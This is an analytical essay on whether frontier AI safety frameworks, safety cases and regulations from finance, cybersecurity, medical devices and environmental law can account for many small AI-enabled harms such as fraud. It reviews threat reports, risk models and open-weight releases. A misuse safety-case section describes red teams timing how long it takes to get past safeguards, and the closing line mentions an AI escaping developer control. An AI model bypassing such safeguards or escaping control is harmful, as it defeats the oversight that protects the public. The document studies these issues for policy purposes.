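| Anthropic | No | No | No | No |

Meta's row is the strongest, but its executives would still have to use their judgement to make a decision based on Cyber 3. If analysts told them that a new model would add $300 million a year to scam losses, they couldn't determine from Meta's framework whether to release it.

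### How independent reviewers scored the frameworks

This lack of numbers is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

The reviewers found that companies generally don't set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. This makes accumulated harm especially hard to judge. Most people would agree, even without a precise limit, that a model shouldn't help someone start a pandemic, but it is less obvious how much extra fraud is acceptable from a model that also helps millions of people with their work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had noted that there was no consensus on how much risk is acceptable even for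 the dangers that frameworks already cover.

The reviewers also found that companies generally don't search systematically for unknown risks. A better search might find more diffuse harms, but companies wouldn't necessarily add them to their frameworks. Meta draws on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses to identify new risks, then includes only those that meet its four criteria. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends using its four features to decide whether a newly discovered risk belongs in a framework. If analysts discovered that an assistant was slowly isolating its users, they might conclude that the harm was real but too gradual to include.

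These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company's practice may be more or less careful than its framework. The scores also predate Meta's 2026 revision, in which the company named the executives responsible for release decisions and promised more detailed reports, but still set no limit on losses from fraud.

### What account bans and threat reports measure

Developers act against small harms mostly through usage policies, which are separate from their safety frameworks. A company forbids fraud and hacking in its terms, looks for users who break the rules, and closes their accounts. Every few months it may publish a *threat report* about the cases it found. Scammers are much more likely to encounter this system than any safeguard a framework requires.

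Much of what is known about AI-assisted extortion and influence campaigns comes from threat reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. But these reports tend to cover striking cases, so a thousand ordinary scams may not appear at all. OpenAI also rates the spread of each influence campaign separately.

A developer usually sees only part of each case. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that attempts to misuse Meta AI for hacking were heavily concentrated in the earlier stages of an attack. Many of these attempts probably lead nowhere, but when one leads to a break-in, the damage happens on the victim's network, where Meta can't see it.

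Some companies also publish large totals, but these count enforcement rather than harm. In *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), Meta said it had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far that year and had disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres in the first half of the year. These figures concern Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp rather than AI models, but an AI developer's count of banned accounts has the same weaknesses.

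The most serious weakness of counting removals is that better detection raises the count. Meta reported that wider use of facial recognition in testing more than doubled the number of scam advertisements using celebrities' images that it could detect and remove. Suppose scammers place a million advertisements and Meta removes 400,000, leaving 600,000 for people to see. If a better detector removes 800,000, the count doubles and only 200,000 are left. The count also doubles if scammers place two million advertisements and Meta still removes 40%, but then 1.2 million are left.

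The numbers of bans and removals also don't measure how much people lost. A gang that opens a new account after every ban may be counted 50 times, while a scammer who never gets caught isn't counted at all. Each removed advertisement counts the same, whether it fooled nobody or had already cost a retired couple their savings.

Meta also said that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months. This is closer to a measure of harm than the number of advertisements Meta removed, because it reflects what people saw. It could still overstate the improvement if people gave up reporting or the advertisements became harder to recognise as scams.

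A company may know more about the scale of a problem than its public counts suggest. According to leaked documents reported by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and described in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from high-risk advertisements, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or a public figure. That figure is Meta's revenue, not the victims' losses, and it covers advertisements regardless of how they were made. Meta objected that the documents gave a selective view because they focused on its efforts "to assess the scale of the challenge" rather than on everything it had done in response.

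## How do other fields count repeated small incidents?

Several other fields already have rules for adding up small incidents or effects. A European bank must report a run of minor computer incidents as one major incident if they share a cause, and a maker of insulin pumps must report a significant rise in minor problems if the rise makes the pumps' risks unacceptable. For decades, American agencies also had to consider the combined effects of unrelated projects before approving roads and mines. Similar rules could cover some AI harms, but most would not cover a million scams by unconnected criminals.

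### Repeated incidents with the same cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms deal with computer failures and attacks. Firms must report "major" incidents to their supervisors, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents are major. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

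- they have happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

The firm must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms and some others are exempt. It then reports the incidents in combined form, according to Springflod's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), a consultancy's copy of the reporting rule.

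NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, has a similar rule for cloud providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks, among others. Its implementing rules have the same six-month window and also require a shared root cause, but companies add up only their financial losses. The total must exceed €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. A cloud provider must report a single complete outage of more than 30 minutes. If it has ten 20-minute outages with the same cause, this rule requires a report only if the losses together exceed that threshold.

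The stated reason for combining incidents in both sets of rules is that repetition can reveal weaknesses in how a company manages risk. The rules are meant to find badly protected companies, not to measure harm to the public, so the financial thresholds cover only the company's own losses. For example, a social network may lose nothing when scammers use it to rob people.

### Forty account takeovers at one bank

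Suppose criminals use AI-written messages to trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. They take over eight accounts a month for five months and steal €3,500 from each. The bank refunds every customer and spends €500 of staff time on each case, so each takeover costs it €4,000.

Under DORA, a major incident must affect a critical service, which can include any financial service that needs a licence. In most cases it must also cross at least two of several thresholds. These include a cost to the bank of more than €100,000 and damage to its reputation, which includes repeated complaints from different customers. A single takeover costs €4,000 and leads to one complaint, so it crosses neither threshold. If the bank only had to assess each incident separately, it would report none of the 40 takeovers, although together they cost it €160,000.

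Under the aggregation rule, the bank's running total is €96,000 after three months and €128,000 after four. By then many customers have also complained, so the takeovers cross both thresholds and the bank must report them as one major incident. It might have to report them a month earlier, because the cost threshold also covers losses that are "likely to exceed" €100,000.

This works only if the takeovers have the same apparent root cause. They clearly do if the criminals all exploited the same weak password-reset page. If 40 scammers each tricked a different customer in a different way, the bank could describe the cause as "phishing" and combine the cases, or find 40 separate causes and report nothing. The regulation doesn't specify how broadly a bank should describe a cause.

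The bank must include refunds in its costs and can't subtract money it later recovers, so harm still counts towards the total after somebody repairs it. But if the bank refused to refund anyone, its own costs would be only €20,000, and it would probably not have to report the takeovers, even though its customers had lost €140,000.

The example also assumes that the bank treats a login with a stolen password as misuse of a customer's account rather than a break-in to its own systems. A malicious break-in to a critical system can count as a major incident by itself if it might lead to data loss, so a strict supervisor might expect 40 separate reports. Lowering the threshold for a dangerous kind of event is another way to make small incidents visible, and it doesn't require anyone to find a link between them.

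If the criminals had robbed one customer at each of 40 banks, no bank would have had two incidents to combine.

### Related attacks on the same company

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. An incident can include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", according to the federal regulation *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, published on eCFR. The definition has no time window, and the company must work out which occurrences are related.

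Lynn's *New Cybersecurity Disclosure Guidance* (2024) reprints the SEC staff's advice on this question, which gives two examples of related attacks. In the first, the same attacker hits a company with many small attacks, similar in form and close in time. In the second, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability. The second applies to the earlier example, in which 50 criminal groups exploit one flaw to break into 10,000 companies. A company attacked by several of the groups would have to consider those attacks together, but it would consider only its own losses, so the $1.5 billion total wouldn't appear in any company's disclosure.

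The SEC considered a broader rule that would have required companies to disclose individually immaterial incidents once they became material in total. It dropped that requirement and instead added related occurrences to its definition of an incident, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*. A company that suffers 30 unrelated attacks in a year can therefore assess each one separately, even if together they cost more than one large attack would.

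The SEC also decided against a financial threshold because an incident can do serious harm that is hard to quantify, such as damage to a company's reputation. This makes its rule better suited to erosive harm than California's $1 billion threshold, but two companies could reach different conclusions about the same series of attacks.

The rule may not last. According to a summary on freewritings.law, five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind or narrow its cybersecurity disclosure requirements, arguing that they give too much weight to one kind of risk. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) calls for removing Item 106, which defines an incident. Item 106 was still in force in mid-June.

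### A rise in minor problems

Medical device makers in the EU must count minor incidents together when they involve the same device or group of devices, even if the incidents don't share a root cause. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This applies only if the increase could change the balance of benefits and risks, and the resulting risks are, or may be, unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

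The manufacturer counts the incidents and compares them with the frequency it originally expected. It chooses the observation period and statistical method, and must record both in its plan for monitoring the device. National authorities can review the report and order the manufacturer to act.

Suppose 10,000 people use a manufacturer's device, and the manufacturer expects 20 of them to report a skin rash each quarter. In one quarter, 32 do. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce 32 or more reports less than 1% of the time, so the manufacturer has good evidence that the rate has risen. But if 16,000 people now use the device, the manufacturer should expect 32 reports. It can tell these cases apart only if it knows the *denominator*, the number of people using the device.

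Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's draft guidance, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a manufacturer that finds a kind of minor incident it didn't foresee should analyse it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then add the incident to its list of expected events. It can then look for an increase. This approach suits AI assistants because their developers can't predict every way the assistants might do harm.

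However, trend reporting detects changes in harm, so it can miss harm that is large but steady. If Americans lost $68 billion to scams every year, there would be no increase to report. As with risk creep, a slow rise could also escape notice if the manufacturer kept updating its baseline. An increase of 5% a quarter compounds to about 80% in three years.

A widely used AI model would have the opposite problem, because with so many requests even a trivial increase is statistically significant. If a developer expected a million scam requests in a quarter and saw 1% more, chance alone would almost never explain the difference, assuming the requests were independent. The European rule avoids too many reports by also requiring the increase to matter for the balance of risks and benefits. An AI developer would find that balance harder to judge, because the people who benefit from a model are often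 not the scammers' victims.

### Harm from unrelated projects

American environmental law went furthest in combining the effects of unrelated actions. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A 1978 definition, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 1508.7 Cumulative impact* (2010), required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. The definition included "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

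Suppose a river can safely absorb 1,000 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and 50 factories already release 20 kilograms each. A 51st factory would add only 2%, but would push the river past its limit. An agency that looked at the new factory alone would miss this. The releases add up because they enter the same river, even if the factories don't share an owner or a root cause.

This approach would also address risk creep, because an agency would consider the fraud each new AI model adds to what earlier models already cause. But such a broad review is expensive and open to dispute, since someone has to decide how far back to look and which future projects to include.

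The government repealed the 1978 definition in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) and restored the duty to consider cumulative effects in 2022. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, then abolished all its regulations under the Act from 11 April 2025 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the council confirmed the change in January 2026 after concluding that it had no authority to bind other agencies.

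Agencies now mainly follow their own procedures. The council's non-binding guidance from September 2025 says the Act doesn't require them to analyse the effects of other projects separate in time or place, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). California's transport department, Caltrans, still offers advice on cumulative impact analysis in its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* because the method can help with reviews under state law.

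### What AI incident databases count

Counting entries in AI incident databases does not give a reliable total of harm, because one entry can cover much more harm than another. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles, which it labels using AI. One entry, the OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Platforms Linked to Scams and Child Harm, Faces Legal Scrutiny* (2026), draws on four articles, two of which the AI labelled as background information rather than reports of an incident. The entry covers scam advertisements aimed at older Americans as well as lawsuits over harm to children. All the victims of those advertisements are therefore part of one entry, while a fake video that embarrassed one politician could be its own entry.

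People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit, and its editors decide which reports describe the same incident. If the same system causes similar harm again in the same way, the editors can list the new case as a "variant" of the first incident instead of as a new one. This keeps repeated events from crowding out unfamiliar ones, which helps people learn how AI systems fail. But it also makes the number of incidents a better measure of how many kinds of failure people have reported than of how often each kind happens.

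Neither database can show how common a harm is, because both depend on what people notice and report. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, and journalists wrote about very few of them. The databases also don't measure how much people use AI. If a database had 50 entries in one year and 100 in the next while AI use tripled, entries would have fallen by a third relative to use. The harm itself could still have risen or fallen, because reporters may have become more or less interested in AI.

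### Which rules could work for AI?

| Rule | Trigger | Time window | What links the events | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance (DORA) | Together they meet the criteria for a major incident | At least two in six months | Same apparent root cause | The financial firm |
| EU digital services (NIS2) | Combined loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover | At least two in six months | Same apparent root cause | The company |
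| US securities | Together they are material to investors | None | Related attacks, such as those by one attacker or through one vulnerability | The company |
| EU medical devices | Significant rise that could make risks unacceptable | Chosen by the manufacturer | Same device or group of devices | The manufacturer |
| US environment (1978 definition, since repealed) | A proposed federal action | Past, present and foreseeable future | Effects on the same environment | The federal agency |

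A rule based on root causes could work for common-cause harm from AI. Suppose a developer finds in its own records that 300 users got around its safeguards with the same trick and each stole $5,000. It could then combine the cases into one $1.5 million incident and fix the weakness.

The rule would do little about a thousand gangs that ask an AI for polite business letters and use them in scams, because the gangs haven't exploited a flaw that the developer could fix. If a regulator called AI itself the root cause, every crime that involved AI would be grouped together, and nobody would know from that what to repair.

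Trend reporting suits unconnected misuse better, because the incidents need only involve the same product, but reliable numbers are hard to find. Behrens and Özcan describe American nuclear limits that apply per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and regulators know how many reactors there are. An AI developer can count conversations on its own service, but nobody can count them for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. A developer's count of scam attempts, like its count of banned accounts, would also rise when detection improved, even if misuse did not.

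Regulators would also have trouble collecting numbers on small AI incidents. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the EU AI Act doesn't define "incident" or require anyone to report incidents that aren't serious.

They would also have to choose between a rate and a total. Suppose a developer detects 1,000 scam attempts in 100 million conversations in one quarter, and 1,500 in 200 million conversations in the next. The rate has fallen by 25%, so the model doesn't seem to have become more dangerous per conversation. But the number of attempts has risen by 50%, and the public may lose more money. A rule triggered only by a rising rate would miss harm that grew because more people were using the model.

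Of these rules, only the environmental one combined harm from unrelated organisations. It relied on a government agency having to decide on each new project. The state laws on advanced AI and the EU AI Act don't require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so no agency has a similar occasion to ask how much the model would add to the harm that others already cause.

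## How could a safety case or risk model cover the total?

A developer could estimate how much harm its model adds in a year, without waiting for a regulator to ask, and argue in a safety case that the total will stay below a limit. In safety cases for misuse, developers usually argue only that a model can't help with one severe scenario, or that safeguards stop people from using it that way.

### What a typical misuse safety case covers

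*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument that an imaginary developer could make about its safeguards. The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant won't raise the expected harm of one kind above a threshold. To support this, it pays a *red team*, people who try to get around the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates how much time a novice would need to cause the harm with and without the assistant, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. If getting around the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, the assistant adds little risk.

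The threshold can be an amount of financial damage per year, but Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes a scammer who gets a usable script in ten minutes. The safety case also covers only one route to harm, and the developer must show separately that the assistant can't cause the same kind of harm in any other way. That would be very hard for fraud, because people commit it in so many ways.

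The effort of defeating safeguards also deters scammers less than it deters someone planning a single attack, because scammers can spread that effort over many targets. If it takes 40 hours to find a trick that works, a scammer who uses it to write to 100,000 people spends less than two seconds per person.

Safeguards that nearly rule out a single complicated plot can still let through a lot of small harm. Suppose they block 99% of harmful requests. A plotter who needs answers to five such requests, with one independent try at each, would get all five about once in 10 billion attempts. Scammers who send 10 million requests would get about 100,000 answers.

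### A claim about added harm per year

A developer could cover the total with a claim about a rate, such as "over the next 12 months, this model will add no more than $100 million to fraud losses". It would need to support this with claims about how much people misuse the model, how often they succeed, how much each victim loses, and how much of the loss would have happened anyway. The values below are invented.

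| Claim | Value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 200 million | Account records |
| Users who commit fraud with the model | 1 in 100,000 | Review of a sample of accounts |
| People each fraudster contacts per month | 5,000 | Usage records and police cases |
| Contacts that lead to a loss | 0.05% | Experiments on fraud |
| Average loss per victim | $3,000 | Victim surveys and complaints |
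| Share of losses due to the model | 30% | Comparison with scammers who don't have it |

With these values, 2,000 fraudsters contact 10 million people a month and find 5,000 victims, who together lose $15 million. That is $180 million a year, of which the model adds $54 million. The claim holds if the values are right.

The 30% is the hardest value to support, but the developer can break it into parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does this for cybercrime by calculating the harm with and without AI and subtracting. Suppose each fraudster would have contacted 4,375 people a month without the model, and 0.04% of them would have lost money. There would then have been 3,500 victims a month instead of 5,000, so the model accounts for 1,500 of the 5,000, or 30%. A reviewer who doubts the 30% can dispute the number of contacts or the success rate.

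The same calculation shows how much harm the safeguards need to prevent. If the limit were $20 million instead of $100 million, the developer would have to eliminate 63% of the added harm. If a red team found a way around the safeguards in an afternoon, that would be good evidence that they didn't achieve this reduction.

Insurers already think this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the expected loss from an insured AI system as severity times probability times usage. Ideally, an insurer would measure usage directly, for example by counting requests, because a product used twice as often has twice as many chances to fail.

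Some developers' thresholds come close to measuring the volume of misuse. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, and an early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity on key tasks. Cheaper attacks could cross these thresholds without being more sophisticated. But a tenfold cut in cost might lead to ten times as many attacks or only slightly more, depending on what else limits attackers.

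A limit on accumulated harm should apply to the expected total, because a limit on the probability of a large loss can allow smaller losses that are certain. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a fictional example in which a developer must keep the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. A model that was certain to add $54 million in fraud every year would comply, and so would one that added $400 million.

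When harm builds up slowly, the developer has time to correct mistakes, which makes a safety case easier to support. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release, and they assume it can fix a problem within a month. Suppose scammers find a trick that triples the model's added harm from $4.5 million a month to $13.5 million. If the developer takes a month to fix it, victims lose an extra $9 million, whereas a month's delay in a pandemic could be disastrous.

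### How errors multiply

The estimates in the table multiply together, so their errors do too. If the number of fraudsters, the number of people each contacts and the success rate are all three times as high as the developer thinks, the added harm is 27 times as high, or about $1.5 billion a year. If all three are a third of what the developer thinks, it is $2 million a year. The developer could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because the evidence is a handful of police cases and an experiment with volunteers.

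Independent errors would partly cancel out. If the developer is 90% sure that each of the three values is right to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent and log-normal, then it can be 90% sure that its estimate of the total is right to within a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. The range narrows to between $8 million and $360 million, which is still too wide to show that the total is below $100 million.

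Assuming that the values are independent is also risky. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current risk models make this assumption, although an AI model that is good at one step of a crime is likely to be good at others. Accounting for these correlations quickly becomes difficult. A calculation with five uncertain values, like the one above, has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. A more detailed calculation can therefore be less reliable than a simple one if analysts have to guess the extra numbers.

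### Published models of cyber misuse

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most detailed public attempt to build such models for cybercrime. Its method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, much as in the fraud example. The aim is for analysts to be able to say, for instance, that they are 90% confident expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level on a test.

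They argue that numerical forecasts are easier to correct than words like "significant". If analysts predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, they would know something was wrong. This check works only for large changes. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, uses victim surveys and security spending to put the world total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $54 million in the fraud example is about 0.01% of $500 billion, so crime statistics could not confirm or refute it. The developer would have to check the separate claims instead.

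In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They divided each attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They first estimated the damage without AI, then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two hacking tests.

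Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

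By these estimates, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The estimated number of successful ransomware attacks also rose much more for small companies than for large ones. Both results fit the idea that AI adds many small harms, but they are weak evidence for it. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, which the researchers partly attribute to the simulated experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI.

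The comparison between human and simulated experts is a real example of errors multiplying. On the ransomware scenario both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, multiplying the three would give a total about 37 times lower. The increases the two groups actually estimated differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

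Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could use AI without any safeguards and that defenders wouldn't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They also had to define each scenario narrowly, so the estimates for all nine don't add up to a total for cybercrime.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in total cyber harm. About 73% of that comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and ransomware attacks on small companies. The estimate for phishing is $19.2 billion, which assumes 16 million extra attempts a year, a 12% success rate and a $10,000 loss per success.

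The researchers chose these inputs rather than measuring them, so the result is not strong evidence that small harms dominate. They say themselves that the large share from small crimes is a modelling choice, not a finding. They started from a $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime and divided it among ten kinds of crime. Uncertainty in that starting figure alone gives a range for the total of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

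The calculation has another weakness as a guide to releasing models. Its main measure of capability, the score on a simulated attack on a company network, affects only its estimate for the more sophisticated crimes. A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year by the same calculation, so a developer that wants to limit small crimes would need a test that predicts them.

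Annual totals can also combine very different risks. Worms are programs that spread by themselves between computers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worms that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars a year to losses if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most advanced attack programs. Phishing causes losses every week, whereas a destructive worm might cause none for years and then $10 billion at once. A developer could add the average annual losses from both, but it should also report the chance of a very bad year.

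A more basic problem is that these models add up only the scenarios somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report concern that many such totals are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but a safety case needs an upper bound on harm. To get closer to one, the developer could regularly search a random sample of conversations for kinds of misuse that its calculation left out, and add an allowance for them. This is more practical for fraud than for catastrophes, where, as Jackson and colleagues point out, there are no past outcomes to test a model against.

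### Several developers, one total

If five developers each add $54 million a year in fraud losses and each has a limit of $100 million, all of them comply while adding a total of $270 million. The obvious remedy is to limit the total. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it can divide among its models' capabilities. A regulator could extend this idea to the whole industry, setting one budget and dividing it among developers according to usage. If the budget were $200 million a year and the five had equal usage, each would have to cut its added losses from $54 million to $40 million.

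Attributing the harm is harder. Suppose two models are equally useful to scammers, and together they add $100 million a year in fraud losses compared with a world that has neither. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the scammers would switch to the other one. If both developers reason this way, neither takes responsibility for any of the $100 million.

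A *Shapley value* avoids this by averaging the harm each model adds over every order in which the models could arrive. In either order, the first model would add $100 million and the second would add nothing, so each developer is responsible for $50 million. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide an increase in risk among its causes, such as more attackers or a higher success rate, and a regulator could use them to divide it among companies. However, the regulator would need an estimate of the harm for every combination of models, and five models have 32 combinations. Dividing the harm in proportion to each model's usage would be cruder but much easier.

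Koessler and colleagues raise the related worry that if developers include competitors' future models when they assess their own, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A shared limit would remove this excuse only if someone enforced it, which a developer's own safety case can't do.

### A baseline that drifts

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models as baselines. It cites a warning by Alaga and Chen that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk could rise without anyone noticing, which is called a "boiling frog" effect.

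Percentages make this easier to miss, and Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. If cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, a 1% increase adds $5 billion. If 20 successive releases each added 1%, the annual damage would rise by 22%, or $110 billion. GovAI notes that some companies regard an increase of about $100 billion as serious enough to call for extra safeguards.

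A safety case or risk model could best cover the total by reporting two figures for each release. One is the harm the model adds beyond that from models already available, which helps in judging whether withholding it would help. The other is the harm all the models together have added since a fixed date, which helps in judging whether the total has become too high.

A fixed baseline gets harder to defend over time. Jackson and colleagues expect that criminals will use AI in so many inconspicuous ways that data on crime committed without it will become scarce. Researchers may then have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks with and without AI. The results without AI might still understate what criminals could do in 2021, because people who have relied on AI for years may be worse at working without it. Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing on baseline figures now and recording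 how they chose them.

### Open-weight models

Without usage records, the developer of an open-weight model can't count the fraudsters or their messages, so the first claims in the table have almost no direct evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that releasing a model's weights doubles the added harm compared with offering the model publicly through the company's own service. That would raise the $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion, but the paper cites no evidence for the doubling.

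A safety case could assess what a model's release adds to the tools people already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and easy to find elsewhere, and recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. Lighter checks are reasonable for a model that writes scam letters if dozens of others already do. But the frontier isn't always the right comparison, because a weaker model could add a lot of fraud if it is the first to clone voices well on an ordinary laptop. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow.

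A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so a promise to fix problems within a month does much less to limit harm. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers shouldn't justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one. Developers should also count harm beyond the first year. If scammers use an open model for five years and it adds $54 million to fraud losses each year, the decision to release it costs victims $270 million.

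After release, the evidence has to come from crimes rather than users. GovAI suggests looking for AI-written code in malicious programs, following what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and watching for changes in how many people fraud operations employ. If scam compounds replaced most of their workers with AI, for example, that would be a strong sign that costs had fallen. Such evidence could support an estimate for all open-weight models together, but it would rarely show which model was responsible.

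### Counting misuse without reading everyone's messages

A company that has usage records still faces a conflict with its users' privacy. Counting requests reveals little about anyone, but it can't distinguish a scammer who writes 5,000 messages from a charity that does the same. To tell them apart, a person or an automated system has to read the messages.

The developer could have software scan the accounts and have people read a small random sample of those it flags. Suppose the software catches 90% of the 2,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It flags about 202,000 accounts, of which only 1,800 belong to fraudsters, so the number of flags is about 100 times the true number of fraudsters. If reviewers read 5,000 of the flagged accounts, they should find about 45 fraudsters, which is enough to estimate the number of flagged fraudsters to within about 30%. They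 would have to read about 4.5 million accounts to find 45 fraudsters by sampling all users at random.

The estimate still depends on how many fraudsters the software misses, which reviewers can't learn from the accounts it flags. Banks or the police could tell the developer about confirmed scammers who used its model. If the software had flagged only 40 of 100 such scammers, the 1,800 flagged fraudsters would imply about 4,500 in total instead of 2,000. But confirmed scammers may be the careless ones, who are easier for everyone to catch, in which case the true number would be higher still.

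This approach reduces the intrusion but does not remove it. Software still scans every account, and people read messages from thousands of them, nearly all belonging to innocent users. A developer could publish only the totals and delete the sampled messages after review, but it would then have less evidence to show an outside auditor.

### Harm without a unit

None of these methods works well for erosive harm. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time, such as labour market disruption. Erosive harms are difficult to cover partly because they can make themselves worse. In the town with the cloned voices, the hospital and other honest callers might stop phoning because so few people answer. A larger share of the remaining calls would then be fraudulent, and even fewer people would answer.

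A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, is one of the main tools for risk models of this kind. Jackson and colleagues say the standard version can't directly represent such a loop, and mention simulating many interacting people or organisations as an alternative when attackers and defenders respond to each other. A researcher could simulate the town in the same way, but would need to know how residents react to each fraudulent call, because otherwise the results would only reflect the researcher's guesses.

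The most practical option is to measure erosive harm in its own unit and set a separate limit for it. The town's health authority could track the share of hospital calls that patients answer and investigate if it fell from 80% to below 70%. It could compare the town with others that had fewer fraudulent calls, to see whether fraud was a likely cause. A single developer could hardly promise in a safety case that the share would stay above 70%, because its model would be only one of many influences. But it could state that its $54 million estimate covers only the money victims lose and leaves out the harm from missed test results.

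## Should frontier safety frameworks cover these harms at all?

Developers could keep their frontier safety frameworks about as narrow as they are now, widen them to include accumulated harm, or leave that harm to public bodies and other companies that can see more of it. People can agree that small harms matter and still disagree about who should deal with them and whether doing so would weaken the work on catastrophes.

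### The case for narrow frameworks

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) rejects what it describes as a popular view in AI safety, that the field should concentrate on the worst catastrophes because the stakes there are highest. A more careful version of the view depends on whether a company can correct its mistake. A company can still add safeguards after learning that its model has increased fraud, but nobody could undo a pandemic that began with a model's advice. Shah and colleagues' strategy of "observe and mitigate" relies on this difference, as do the Frontier Model Forum's criteria for choosing risks.

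Police, banks, insurers and consumer agencies have dealt with fraud and hacking since long before AI, and they can act against a scam whatever tools the scammer used. No institution has similar experience with an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

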